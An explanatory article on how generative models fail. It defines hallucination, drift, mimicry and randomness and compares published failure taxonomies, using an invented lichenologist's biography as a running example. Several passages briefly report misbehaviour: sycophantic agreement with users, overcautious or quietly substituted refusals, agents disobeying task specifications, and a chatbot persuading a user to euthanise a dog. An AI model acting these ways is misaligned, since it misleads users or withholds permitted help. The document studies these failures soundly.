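# Failure modes in generative models: hallucination, drift, mimicry and randomness

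## How generative models produce output, and four ways it goes wrong

A generative model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one kind, the large language model, which writes text. All generative models sometimes produce bad output, and people commonly call nearly any such failure a "hallucination".

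The word "hallucination" covers too much. *Problem Patterns in AI* (2026), a blog post that deals partly with AI-made slide decks, describes models that keep adding unrequested commentary to slides even after explicit instructions to stop. This commentary isn't a factual error, and the blogger doubts that "hallucination" is a useful name for it. A false date, a contradiction on page nine, a paragraph copied from an obituary and a lapse into gibberish are also bad output, but they do different kinds of damage, and a fix for one may do nothing for another. The names hallucination, drift, mimicry and randomness can help distinguish them. Understanding how a model writes, which is simpler than most people expect, makes it easier to see why the same model can fail in all four ways.

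### One token at a time

A language model, in the technical sense, predicts the next word from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for". An English speaker can guess that "all" might come next and that "of" almost certainly won't. The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word.

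"Word" is a simplification, because the unit is a token, which can be a whole word or part of one. Software cuts text into tokens before the network processes it. A token is often a whole word in English, but tokens tend to be smaller in other languages. In the textbook's German example, *Trägheit* ("inertia") takes three tokens and even *Ist* ("is") takes two.

The network first produces a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. Scores can be any number, including negative ones, so a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary. "All" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5, and softmax converts those scores to 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent.

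Then the software draws one token at random, weighted by the probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds that token to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the network, which scores the whole vocabulary again. This time "the" gets a probability of 77 percent. The loop repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. Generating output one token at a time, with each token conditioned on everything before it, is called autoregressive generation. The context is all the text the model can read at a given step, including its own earlier output, and it can run to hundreds of thousands of words.

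Always choosing the most probable token, a method known as greedy decoding, produces generic and often repetitive text. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities can instead produce weird sentences. Each strange token is very unlikely, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that the vocabulary contains so many of them that together they are likely enough to appear fairly often. If they held 1 percent of the probability at every step, a 500-token text would have less than a 1 percent chance of containing none of them.

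Developers usually adjust the model's probabilities before sampling by setting the temperature, a number by which the software divides every score before applying softmax. A low temperature sharpens the probabilities, so the model nearly always picks the most likely token, while a high one flattens them and gives unlikely tokens a real chance. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *The temperature parameter* (2026) shows this with a request for an unconventional cat name. Three tries at 0.2 all gave some version of "Sir Whiskerflame", while the suggestions at 1.4 included Zorblax and SpaghettiOs.

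The basic loop has no step that checks a token against the world. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the loop always produces some token, whether the training text was full of the relevant facts or had none of them. The model can output "I don't know", but only as one more possible string of tokens. The loop also can't delete earlier tokens. A model can correct an error further on, but the error stays in the context along with the correction, and both affect every later draw. Products add search tools and second passes, which mostly work by putting more text into the context.

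### What training fixes

How a network scores tokens depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network does the same prediction task on text whose continuation already exists. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so it is largest when the network put nearly all the probability on wrong tokens. It is about 0.7 if the correct token got 50 percent and about 4.6 if it got 1 percent.

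The network stores facts in its parameters as a by-product of learning to predict text, without being given a list of them. For example, completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires something like the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote it. The network picks up biases in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The professor said that", which a model may learn to complete with "he".

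Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and then on pairs of answers in which one has been marked as better, usually by a person. After that, ordinary use doesn't change the model's parameters. A prompt or a long conversation changes only the context, and therefore the activity inside the network.

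An error can therefore come from the parameters or from the random draw. A falsehood repeated often in the training text is in the parameters, so it will tend to recur on every run. If the error came from a bad draw, a second try may well avoid it. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly separates false statements into persistent errors and random but plausible ones, and notes that existing benchmarks don't measure the difference.

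Temperature affects only generation. The University of New Mexico page also shows a small open model's answers, at three temperatures, to a question about the origin of "Kannon", the Japanese name of a Buddhist figure of compassion. The core of the etymology stayed accurate at all three, though one answer at 1.4 gave the Sanskrit name in the wrong script. These few answers to one question illustrate the point but are weak evidence for it.

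Training and use also differ in what the network gets as input. During pretraining, it always gets the correct text up to the current position, even where its own prediction was wrong. This is called teacher forcing. During generation, it gets whatever it has produced so far. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't train it to continue from its own mistakes.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from a full frame of random noise. At each step, a trained network estimates which part of the frame is noise, and the software removes a little of it. After many steps, a picture remains. Each step revises the whole image, whereas a language model only adds to the end of its text.

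### One biography, four failures

In an invented example, somebody asks a chatbot for a long biography of Ruth Oakshott, a botanist who studied lichens for forty years, published a dozen papers and got one obituary in a local newspaper.

The second paragraph includes a medal from the Linnean Society that Oakshott never won. This is hallucination, which is plausible content that is false or that the source given to the model doesn't support. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts hallucinations by whether they violate factuality, which is agreement with the world, or faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied input. If the user had pasted in the obituary and asked for a summary, the medal would have been both false and unsupported by the source.

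The usual suspected cause is weak grounding. Grounding means tying output to something outside the model's own predictions, such as a document, a tool result or an observation. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) locates the failure at the point where the model outputs text based only on learned patterns as if evidence supported it. This explanation fits the medal well. Biographies of scientists often mention prizes, so a medal is a likely continuation of "in 1961 she received the". The context contains no record of Oakshott's life that would make a different continuation more likely.

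Drift is gradual departure from an earlier goal, fact, role or style as an output or conversation lengthens. The output loses coherence, which is its consistency with itself and with what it established earlier. For example, the biography opens with Oakshott's birth in Leeds, but some three thousand words later she retires to "her native Aberdeen". Even if she really did come from Aberdeen, and the later sentence is true, the biography is incoherent because it gives her two birthplaces.

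The common explanation for drift is poor state tracking. State tracking means keeping an up-to-date record of a situation that changes step by step. The basic loop keeps no separate notes, as a human biographer would, so the network has to recover "born in Leeds" from thousands of tokens back whenever it matters. Oakshott's workplace and colleagues are harder to track than a birthplace because they change from chapter to chapter.

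The paragraph on her last years reads rather well, because a journalist wrote it. It matches the obituary word for word. Mimicry means reproducing training examples or common patterns where the user wanted something new or reasoned. Every fact in the paragraph may be right. What has gone is authenticity, in the narrow sense of new generation as opposed to copying from training data. (People also use the word for human authorship, or for photographs that nobody has doctored. Those are separate questions.)

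This kind of copying depends on memorization, in which a model stores specific training examples and can reproduce them. The proposed cause is overfitting, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of performance on new ones. It would be slightly surprising for a model to memorize a single obituary from a local paper, unless dozens of websites had reprinted it. A loosely related failure is mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow part of the range of valid outputs. For example, the chatbot might open every scientist's life story with a curious child in a garden, without copying any identifiable source.

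Near the end, a clause about spores breaks off into a list of publishers, a heading appears mid-sentence, and the last lines are fragments of two languages. Every draw in the loop is random, so as the name of a failure, "randomness" means something narrower, which is disorder in the output that comes from how the software draws tokens rather than from what the model has learned. It destroys structure, the ordering of an output by grammar, format and argument. A likely cause is a sampling temperature set too high. One odd token can also make another more likely, because it becomes part of the context.

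| Failure | What is lost | When it usually shows | Cause most often proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Factuality | At any point, including the first sentence | Weak grounding |
| Drift | Coherence | Late in a long output or conversation | Poor state tracking |
| Mimicry | Authenticity | When a request comes close to text that was common in training | Overfitting |
| Randomness | Structure | At high temperature, and more visibly as odd tokens pile up | Sampling temperature |

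This division is provisional, with no author to credit, and the table's claims still need testing. Some already look doubtful, and the timing column has the least evidence. Codefinity, which sells programming courses, teaches that degradation is often more noticeable in longer outputs. That sounds right, but a course page is weak evidence for it.

The causes in the table are also hard to separate. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, lists overfitting among the causes of hallucination, but the table puts the two in different rows. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* describes systems whose internal state stays consistent while the answer breaks earlier commitments, so a good internal record evidently doesn't guarantee a coherent answer. *From Loops to Oops* is probably the hardest to fit into the table. It treats repetition,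 degenerate text and hallucination as fallbacks that all appear when a model is uncertain, and it finds a consistent order among them as models become more advanced. If one condition underlies several failures, giving each row its own cause is a mistake, or at least leaves out something the rows share.

Researchers also disagree on the names. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that only 35 percent of recent hallucination papers define the term as confident incorrectness. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non‑deterministic drift in large language models*, uses "drift" for variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, which is closer to the randomness row. *HAD* (2025) counts internal inconsistency as a kind of hallucination, so it would put Oakshott's second birthplace in the same category as her medal. Vinay (2025), in *A System-Level Taxonomy of Failure Modes in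 Large Language Model Applications*, uses fifteen categories.

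## Existing schemes for classifying failures

What a scheme sorts by matters more than how many categories it has. The medal that the chatbot wrongly credited to Ruth Oakshott can be classified by five criteria. A scheme based on visible symptoms would file it under false statements. One based on internal causes would distinguish between training text that held a wrong claim about her and training text that held no claim at all. One based on place in the system would depend on whether the model invented the medal or a search tool fetched a page about another Oakshott. One based on time of onset would count it as an early failure, since it came in the second paragraph. One based on harm might rate it as harmless, or as serious if a museum engraves it on a plaque. All five classifications can be right at once, so published taxonomies rarely have matching categories.

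A good classification sorts cases by one property at a time. Its categories don't overlap, and they cover every case without a large "other" category. Two people who apply it separately should mostly choose the same label, and the label should help somebody decide what to do next. Few schemes for classifying AI failures meet all of these criteria, and some weren't designed to.

### What a reader can see

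*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful attempt to sort failures by symptom. It introduces SCARECROW, a scheme that ordinary readers use to mark errors in news text. The strongest model tested was GPT-3, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the method is less dated.

They started from linguistics and from errors they had seen in generated text, then revised the categories over several pilots in which 30 crowd workers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs. A category also had to be something that an ordinary person could learn to spot with one or two hours of training. They ended up with ten:

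- Language errors: grammar and usage, off-prompt (unrelated to the opening sentence, or in conflict with it), redundant, self-contradiction, and incoherent.
- Factual errors: bad math, encyclopedic (facts the reader knows are wrong), and commonsense.
- Reader issues: technical jargon and "needs Google". These aren't errors as such, only passages that a reader can't judge without outside help.

In the main study, readers saw the first sentence of a real news article and then a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens. Either one of four models or the journalist had written the paragraph, and the readers didn't know which. All the readers had passed a paid qualification test, and ten of them annotated each paragraph. They produced about 13,000 annotations of 1,300 paragraphs. In total they marked over 41,000 spans, giving each an error type, a severity and a written explanation.

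How much the readers agreed depends on the measure used. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was above 0.6 for every error type and above 0.8 for most. But text that nobody marked contributed a lot to those values. About 99 percent of tokens had no bad-math label, for instance, so readers agreed about nearly all of them. Dou and colleagues therefore also looked only at tokens that at least one reader had marked with a given error, and counted how many a second reader had marked with the same error. The share ranged from 12 to 61 percent, depending on the error type. Even for the type with the highest share, only one of the ten readers had marked the error in about four in ten of these tokens.

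The result on decoding is the part of the study that matters most here. Dou and colleagues ran GPT-3 with fourteen combinations of sampling settings, without changing the model itself. One setting was the frequency penalty, which lowers a token's raw score each time the token appears:

new score = old score − (times already used × penalty)

The penalty was either 0 or 1. At 1, a token that has appeared three times loses three points, which cuts its weight in the softmax formula by a factor of about 20.

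Greedy decoding with no penalty was the worst of the fourteen. Readers marked more of its text as wrong than they did for GPT-2 XL, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters. Adding the penalty made greedy decoding the best of the fourteen, with about as few marked errors as the journalists' own paragraphs.

Raising the sampling temperature also increased off-prompt errors and reduced redundant ones. The frequency penalty lowered the total number of errors at every temperature tested. So the four-way division's link between sampling temperature and one kind of failure is too simple, even for paragraphs this short.

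GPT-3's best text may have had as few marked errors as human text, but many of the marks were probably wrong. One of the researchers checked 160 marked errors by hand, and from that sample they estimated that 48 percent of the marks on GPT-3's best text were real errors, compared with 9 percent for the human text. If the totals were about equal, GPT-3 still made roughly five times as many real errors. Most marks in their pilots had been right, so readers apparently keep marking errors even when there are few to find.

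### Where and when a system breaks

Vinay sorts fifteen failure modes by where they arise. Five arise before the model generates anything, for example because the prompt is ambiguous or the start of a long conversation no longer fits in the context. Five arise inside the model, including hallucination, self-contradiction and overconfidence. The other five arise afterwards in the surrounding software, for example when a model calls a tool that doesn't exist or the software sends requests to a weaker model to save money.

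This scheme suits an engineer, who needs to know which component to inspect. It is much less useful to a reader who has only the text, because different failures can produce the same text. Oakshott's second birthplace would be an input failure if "born in Leeds" had dropped out of the context, and a reasoning failure if the words were still there and the network didn't use them. Vinay also draws the modes from published work rather than from a set of labelled outputs, and the result is slightly inconsistent. The abstract lists "version drift" among the fifteen modes, but the taxonomy has no such entry.

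Several of Vinay's modes take their names from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). A multi-agent system consists of several language-model agents that divide up a task and exchange messages. Cemri and colleagues developed the taxonomy from 150 traces (logs of such systems at work) and released a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks. MAST sorts fourteen failure modes into three groups. The first covers failures of system design, such as an agent disobeying its task specification. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input. The third covers failures of verification, in which a result is checked incorrectly or not at all.

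The human annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa compares two annotators' agreement with what luck would give them:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the annotators agreed, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Cemri and colleagues also had a language model do the labelling, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports its accuracy against the experts as 94 percent, with a kappa of 0.77. If both figures describe the same decisions, the formula gives a chance agreement of about 74 percent. That is plausible, because most of the fourteen modes are probably absent from any one trace, so an annotator who nearly always answers "no" will usually be right.

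MAST also includes time of onset. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains that each mode typically emerges at a particular stage of a workflow (before, during or after execution), and that some problems span more than one stage. These stages don't capture position in a text, which is the onset that matters for Oakshott's birthplace, three thousand words in.

Categories that produce high agreement on one set of systems may not suit others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each hold a private context. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, can't occur in this setting, and some of the failures that do occur have no MAST counterpart. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that anchored on a midpoint while trying to reach consensus, a failure that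 doesn't fit cleanly into any single MAST mode. Automatic labelling also adds noise. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges can disagree on fine-grained failure labels even with identical inputs and definitions.

### Failures nobody complains about

Among these schemes, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) has the largest labelled sample of ordinary conversations. The researchers took 196,704 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and excluded about 28,000 that ended in an immediate refusal. Of the rest, 29,640 contained a clear failure to do what the user wanted, and in 78 percent of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

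Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, with 28 possible tags such as false confidence, repetition and self-contradiction. Potts and Sudhof then defined eight "archetypes" of invisible failure as simple rules over the tags:

| Archetype | Tag or tags that define it |
|---|---|
| Confidence trap | False confidence |
| Silent mismatch | Misunderstanding, implicit refusal or factual error |
| Drift | Off-topic drift |
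| Death spiral | Repetition |
| Contradiction unravel | Self-contradiction |
| Walkaway | User abandonment |
| Partial recovery | Recovery, self-correction, or partial or full success |
| Mystery failure | Nothing except the failure itself |

A conversation can fit several archetypes, and Potts and Sudhof examine which ones occur together. The mystery failure, a category for failures that don't fit the other archetypes, is the third most common of the eight.

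Drift is the most common type, but Potts and Sudhof use the word differently, to mean that the chatbot addresses a related goal instead of the one the user had. This can happen in a single reply, and 63.5 percent of the conversations in their sample have only one user turn. These single-turn conversations also make the 78 percent figure somewhat less striking, because a user who writes once and leaves has had no chance to complain. Among conversations with more than one user turn, the invisible share drops to 54.7 percent.

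The check on the labels is weaker than the one for MAST. Potts and Sudhof tuned the labelling on 60 hand-reviewed transcripts, then each read 100 more alongside Claude's analyses. They found the labels good, but they weren't independent annotators, because they saw Claude's labels as they read, and they report no agreement coefficient between people. They also had two other models label a sample of 2,000. Claude Opus 4.6 gave much the same distribution, while GPT-5.2 found far more mystery failures. Potts and Sudhof conclude that GPT-5.2 is worse at labelling. That may be right, but the two Claude models might also agree because they share the same tendencies.

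### Causes and clinical names

In *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, Beyer (2026) argues for classifying failures by cause because the cause determines the fix. Beyer bases this on more than 660 hours of work with Claude, mostly legal research. Beyer objects that official frameworks put six different faults under "hallucination" or "confabulation". For example, extra source material helps when the model has invented something to fill a gap, but it is the wrong remedy when the model has already pulled in the wrong material.

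The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Beyer was the only user, and arrived at many of the 22 patterns by asking Claude what type of mistake it had just made. The same essay warns that a model's explanation of its own error is almost always a rationalization. If that's right, some of the patterns may be rationalizations too.

Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) is laid out like a psychiatric manual. It lists 32 dysfunctions on seven axes, which run from "epistemic" (failures of knowing) to "revaluation" (a system reinterprets or subverts its basic values). Ordinary hallucination appears as Synthetic Confabulation (*Confabulatio Simulata*). Watson and Hessami stress that the psychiatric framing is an analogy, and that they aren't claiming machines are conscious or literally ill. They collected the dysfunctions from the research literature and publicly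 documented incidents, using qualitative analysis rather than an experiment.

Watson and Hessami admitted a dysfunction only if it was persistent and patterned, significantly impaired the system, and had a plausible, distinct cause. Because a dysfunction must persist, they label a tendency of a whole system, whereas Dou and colleagues label a span of text, Potts and Sudhof a conversation, and Cemri and colleagues a trace. One false medal therefore wouldn't qualify, though a habit of inventing medals might. The requirement of a distinct cause is harder to meet, because researchers still dispute the causes of many AI failures. Watson and Hessami say they aim to classify by behaviour, but under this requirement a behaviour gets its own entry only if somebody can propose a separate cause for it.

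The clinical names do separate some failures that look alike. In this scheme, a chatbot that invents facts about lichens has a failure of knowing, while one that invents a childhood for itself has a disorder of self-concept. It is still unclear whether the two need different fixes.

### Who gets hurt

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, gathered 499 reported incidents from two public databases and coded each one for the people it harmed, the kind of harm, and every failure that contributed. Their codebook adapts earlier taxonomies and has 41 harms and 14 failure modes. They group the failure modes by the stage at which they arise: design, development and evaluation, release, or use.

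Two of the researchers trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. Consensus makes the dataset cleaner, but it doesn't show how often a third person would have picked the same codes. Where a report didn't establish that harm had occurred, the researchers coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong.

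Hallucination contributed to 56 of the 499 incidents. Malicious use contributed to 198, many involving deepfakes for impersonation, fraud or pornography. In such cases the model usually did what its user wanted, so a scheme that covers only faulty output would miss the most common source of reported harm. Li and colleagues warn that incidents that attract news coverage, such as deepfakes, may be overreported.

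Bad output also does not always cause harm on its own. When somebody presented false AI-generated information in court, Li and colleagues coded the case as both hallucination and improper use, because the harm required both a false statement and a person who hadn't checked it.

### Where the four-way division fits

Oakshott's biography can be used to test four of these schemes. The table shows where each of the biography's four faults most likely belongs in each scheme, based on the scheme's definitions.

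| Scheme | Medal she never won | Second birthplace | Copied obituary | Gibberish at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Needs Google | Self-contradiction | No category | Grammar, off-prompt or incoherent |
| Vinay | Hallucination | Self-contradiction, or loss of context | No category | No category |
| Potts and Sudhof | Confidence trap | Contradiction unravel | No archetype | A "malfunction" tag, but no archetype of its own |
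| Li and colleagues | Hallucination | No clear category | Failure to comply with contextual norms | Failure to comply with contextual norms |

The claim about the medal is classified as "needs Google" because hardly any reader would know it was false. A scheme based on what readers notice will catch only clumsy hallucinations.

Copying is nearly absent from these schemes. Readers can't see it, and Dou and colleagues deliberately excluded it by using news articles from January 2020, which GPT-3 couldn't reproduce because they were later than its training text. Li and colleagues mention "parroting", but they put it in the same class as gibberish because both fail to meet a user's expectations. They record the loss of copyright and similar rights as a harm in 69 incidents. The four-way division therefore adds something by making mimicry a separate category.

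The division of failures into hallucination, drift, mimicry and randomness fails the first test of a good classification because it doesn't sort by a single criterion. A reader finds hallucination by comparing the output with the world or a source, drift by comparing a later passage with an earlier one, and mimicry by comparing the output with the training data. Randomness is defined partly by its cause, which nobody can establish from the output alone because a badly trained model could produce the same gibberish at any temperature.

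One output can fail several of these comparisons, so the categories overlap. If Oakshott's obituary had her date of death wrong, the copied paragraph would be both mimicry and hallucination. Potts and Sudhof reprint a real case of overlap. A user asked a chatbot which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and it named Baltimore. Over the next few questions it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago, and then named Chicago as the city with the most. Potts and Sudhof classify this as both a confidence trap and a contradiction unravel. In the four-way division it is both a hallucination and a loss of coherence, although "drift" is a poor name for a change that took only four short questions.

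One failure can also hide another. GPT-2 Small, the weakest model that Dou and colleagues tested, contradicted itself less than most of the stronger ones. They suggest that its text was so incoherent and off-topic that it seldom made a point clear enough to contradict. Enough randomness in a text would hide drift in the same way. It is therefore safer to let several of the four names apply to one output, much as Potts and Sudhof do, than to expect exactly one to fit.

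The division doesn't cover every kind of failure either, and reasoning errors are the largest gap. One of Dou and colleagues' examples of bad math is the claim that half of ten apples is four. The claim is false, so it fits the definition of hallucination, but weak grounding is a poor explanation for it because the sentence contains all the necessary information. An invalid argument can also reach a true conclusion, in which case it may contain no false statement.

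Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can cause failures that belong in more than one row. If a user insists on the wrong year for Oakshott's birth and the chatbot agrees, the new answer is false and contradicts the old one. The cause may be neither weak grounding nor poor state tracking. *Psychopathia Machinalis* has an entry for putting a user's emotional comfort above accuracy, "Parasitic Hyperempathy", and traces such problems to excessive efforts to make a system helpful. Praise for a bad poem is even harder to classify because it may contain no factual claim.

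Refusals have no row. If a chatbot declines to write about Oakshott's family on grounds of privacy, its reply may be true, coherent, original and well ordered, but the user still doesn't get the biography. Potts and Sudhof tag both open refusals and quiet ones, where the chatbot substitutes something else without saying so. Watson and Hessami use the term "Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome" for a system whose moral caution is so rigid that it stops being useful.

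The four categories also omit a related failure, in which the chatbot doesn't ask a question it should have asked. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus to review 1,038 of the failed conversations. It classified 79 percent as cases where the chatbot had produced an answer instead of clarifying what the user meant, though this figure is only one model's assessment of another's work. In one of these cases, a teacher wanted 75 words of directions for a school meeting, and the chatbot wrote generic ones that ran over the limit without asking about grade or subject. The closest category is mimicry, in its loose sense of falling back on common patterns, but readers couldn't tell from that label that a question was missing.

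Repetition is hard to classify for a different reason. In SCARECROW, it became more common as sampling became less random. If repetition is caused by the way the software picks tokens, it belongs in the row for randomness, even though greedy decoding involves no chance.

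## Hallucination: false or unsupported content

One of the two main ways researchers classify hallucinations is by what the output contradicts. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts something the user supplied, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or the outside world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, both from the open model DeepSeek-V3. When they asked it how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt and has only one. They also asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

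The second division, between factuality and faithfulness, gives the same result as the first for many sentences, but not all. Suppose a user pastes in Ruth Oakshott's obituary and asks for a summary. The obituary correctly credits her with twelve papers but gives her birth year as 1921, a misprint for 1912.

| Sentence in the summary | Faithful to the obituary? | True? | Intrinsic or extrinsic? |
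|---|---|---|---|
| She published twenty papers | No | No | Both |
| She was born in 1912 | No | Yes | Intrinsic |
| She was born in 1921 | Yes | No | Extrinsic |
| She won a Linnean Society medal (not in the obituary) | No | No | Extrinsic |
| She played the organ in her village church (not in the obituary) | No | Yes | Neither |

The schemes disagree most on the last row. The organ is unsupported, so it's a hallucination by the faithfulness standard. But it contradicts neither the obituary nor the world, so it fits neither of the other two labels as Kalai and colleagues define them. Some researchers would still call it "extrinsic" because they use the term more broadly, for anything the source can't confirm.

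The sentence with the correct birth year is also awkward to classify, because the label depends on what the summary was for. It gave the right answer to a user who wanted the truth about Oakshott, but misled, without warning, a user who wanted to know what the obituary contains.

### Eleven categories

*HAD* (2025) has a more detailed scheme, with eleven categories grouped under faithfulness and factuality. The examples here are invented, and most come from the same hypothetical summary of the obituary.

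| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: instructions | Wrong type of task | The chatbot translates the obituary |
| Faithfulness: instructions | Missed requirement | The summary runs to 900 words when the user asked for 100 |
| Faithfulness: input | Contradiction with the input | Twenty papers |
| Faithfulness: input | Baseless information | The church organ |
| Faithfulness: input | Omission | No mention of lichens |
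| Faithfulness: internal | Contradiction within the output | Two birthplaces |
| Faithfulness: internal | Structural incoherence | The same sentence about Leeds, three times |
| Factuality: contradiction | Recall error | "Lichens are a kind of moss" |
| Factuality: contradiction | Inference error | Oakshott gets the credit for her supervisor's discovery |
| Factuality: fabrication | Fabricated entity | A "Pennine Lichen Institute" that never existed |
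| Factuality: fabrication | Fictional attribution | A remark to a colleague that nobody can confirm or refute |

Several of these don't fit the idea of hallucination as making things up. A summary that is too long isn't false, and three identical sentences about Leeds are closer to the "loss of structure" category in the four-way division.

Whether the medal is a recall error or a fictional attribution depends partly on how good the archives are, which has nothing to do with the model. It's a recall error if a list of the society's medallists disproves the claim, but a fictional attribution if the records burned in 1940.

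The same project used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to insert errors of each type into correct text, then trained smaller models to find, classify and correct them. The main one, with 14 billion parameters, correctly classified samples as hallucinated or clean 89 percent of the time. It did badly on factual errors, mainly because it labeled them clean. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its reported errors that are real, was only 36 out of 100 for recall errors and 27 for inference errors. The researchers blame insufficient background knowledge, which is plausible, since a detector can check a summary against its source document but can't catch a wrong date if it has no record of the right one.

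The labels are fairly reliable, with some reservations. Two annotators agreed on 81 percent of the test items, but they only had to judge whether an inserted error matched its intended type and met a few other criteria, which is easier than choosing one of eleven types from scratch.

### Why a base model produces errors

Kalai and colleagues start with "Is-It-Valid", the task of judging whether a given piece of text is valid, which is simpler than generating text. They argue that a system that can't tell valid text from errors can't reliably generate only valid text.

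The formal version divides all the plausible strings a model might produce into valid ones (V) and errors (E), and assumes that the training text contains no errors. A classifier then labels each item in a test set as valid or invalid. Half the items are valid strings drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it assigns a probability to every string. Kalai and colleagues count a string as "labelled valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove this:

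err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the share of test items it mislabels, |V| is the number of valid strings, and δ measures miscalibration. When the last two terms are small, a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it mislabels test items.

The reasoning is short. The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both of them cost something in generation:

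- It can pass an error as valid. In that case the model gave the error a probability above 1/|E|, and that probability is also the chance of generating it.
- It can reject a valid string. In that case the model gave too little probability to something that people really write. Probabilities add up to 1, so the missing share is somewhere else. In a calibrated model, it's on other strings below the threshold. Valid strings down there can hold at most |V|/|E| between them, so the remainder falls on errors.

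The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up only half the test.

For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or about half a percent, because each person has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. A model that mislabels 10 percent of the test therefore generates errors at a rate of at least about 19.5 percent minus δ. For a true-or-false question, the second term is so large that the bound no longer guarantees any errors, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

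This result is useful because people have studied classification errors for decades and understand where they come from. Some errors occur because the model can't represent the pattern. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them. If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only choices and both prompts are equally common, it will be wrong half the time, however much text it trains on.

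Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is probably a milder case of the same thing. The network receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted reliably. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, missing data didn't cause the miscounting.

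They also list problems that are computationally too hard, prompts unlike anything in the training text, and falsehoods in that text, which a model may repeat. In this account, writing one token at a time isn't the root of the problem, because the proof applies to any model that learns a probability distribution over text.

### What calibration has to do with it

Forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which they gave a 30 percent chance. The δ in the bound measures calibration in a weaker sense, at a single threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all strings whose probability under the model is above 1/|E| and how often those strings occur in the training distribution.

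Pretraining tends to close this gap. Suppose the model puts 70 percent of its probability on those strings, but the text contains them only 60 percent of the time. Scaling their probabilities down slightly and all the others up would reduce the training loss, so a network flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with a small δ. This standard is easy to meet, since even a useless model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero.

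Without calibration, though, there's no guaranteed minimum of errors. A program never hallucinates if it answers "I don't know" to everything, or if it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and declines everything else. Both programs have a large δ because they put their probability on responses that are uncommon in the training text.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (a form of post-training) and less so afterward. The bound may therefore be of little use for the assistants people talk to. It explains where the errors come from, but not why some remain after post-training.

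### Facts that appear only once

The paper's best-known result extends 2024 work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong.

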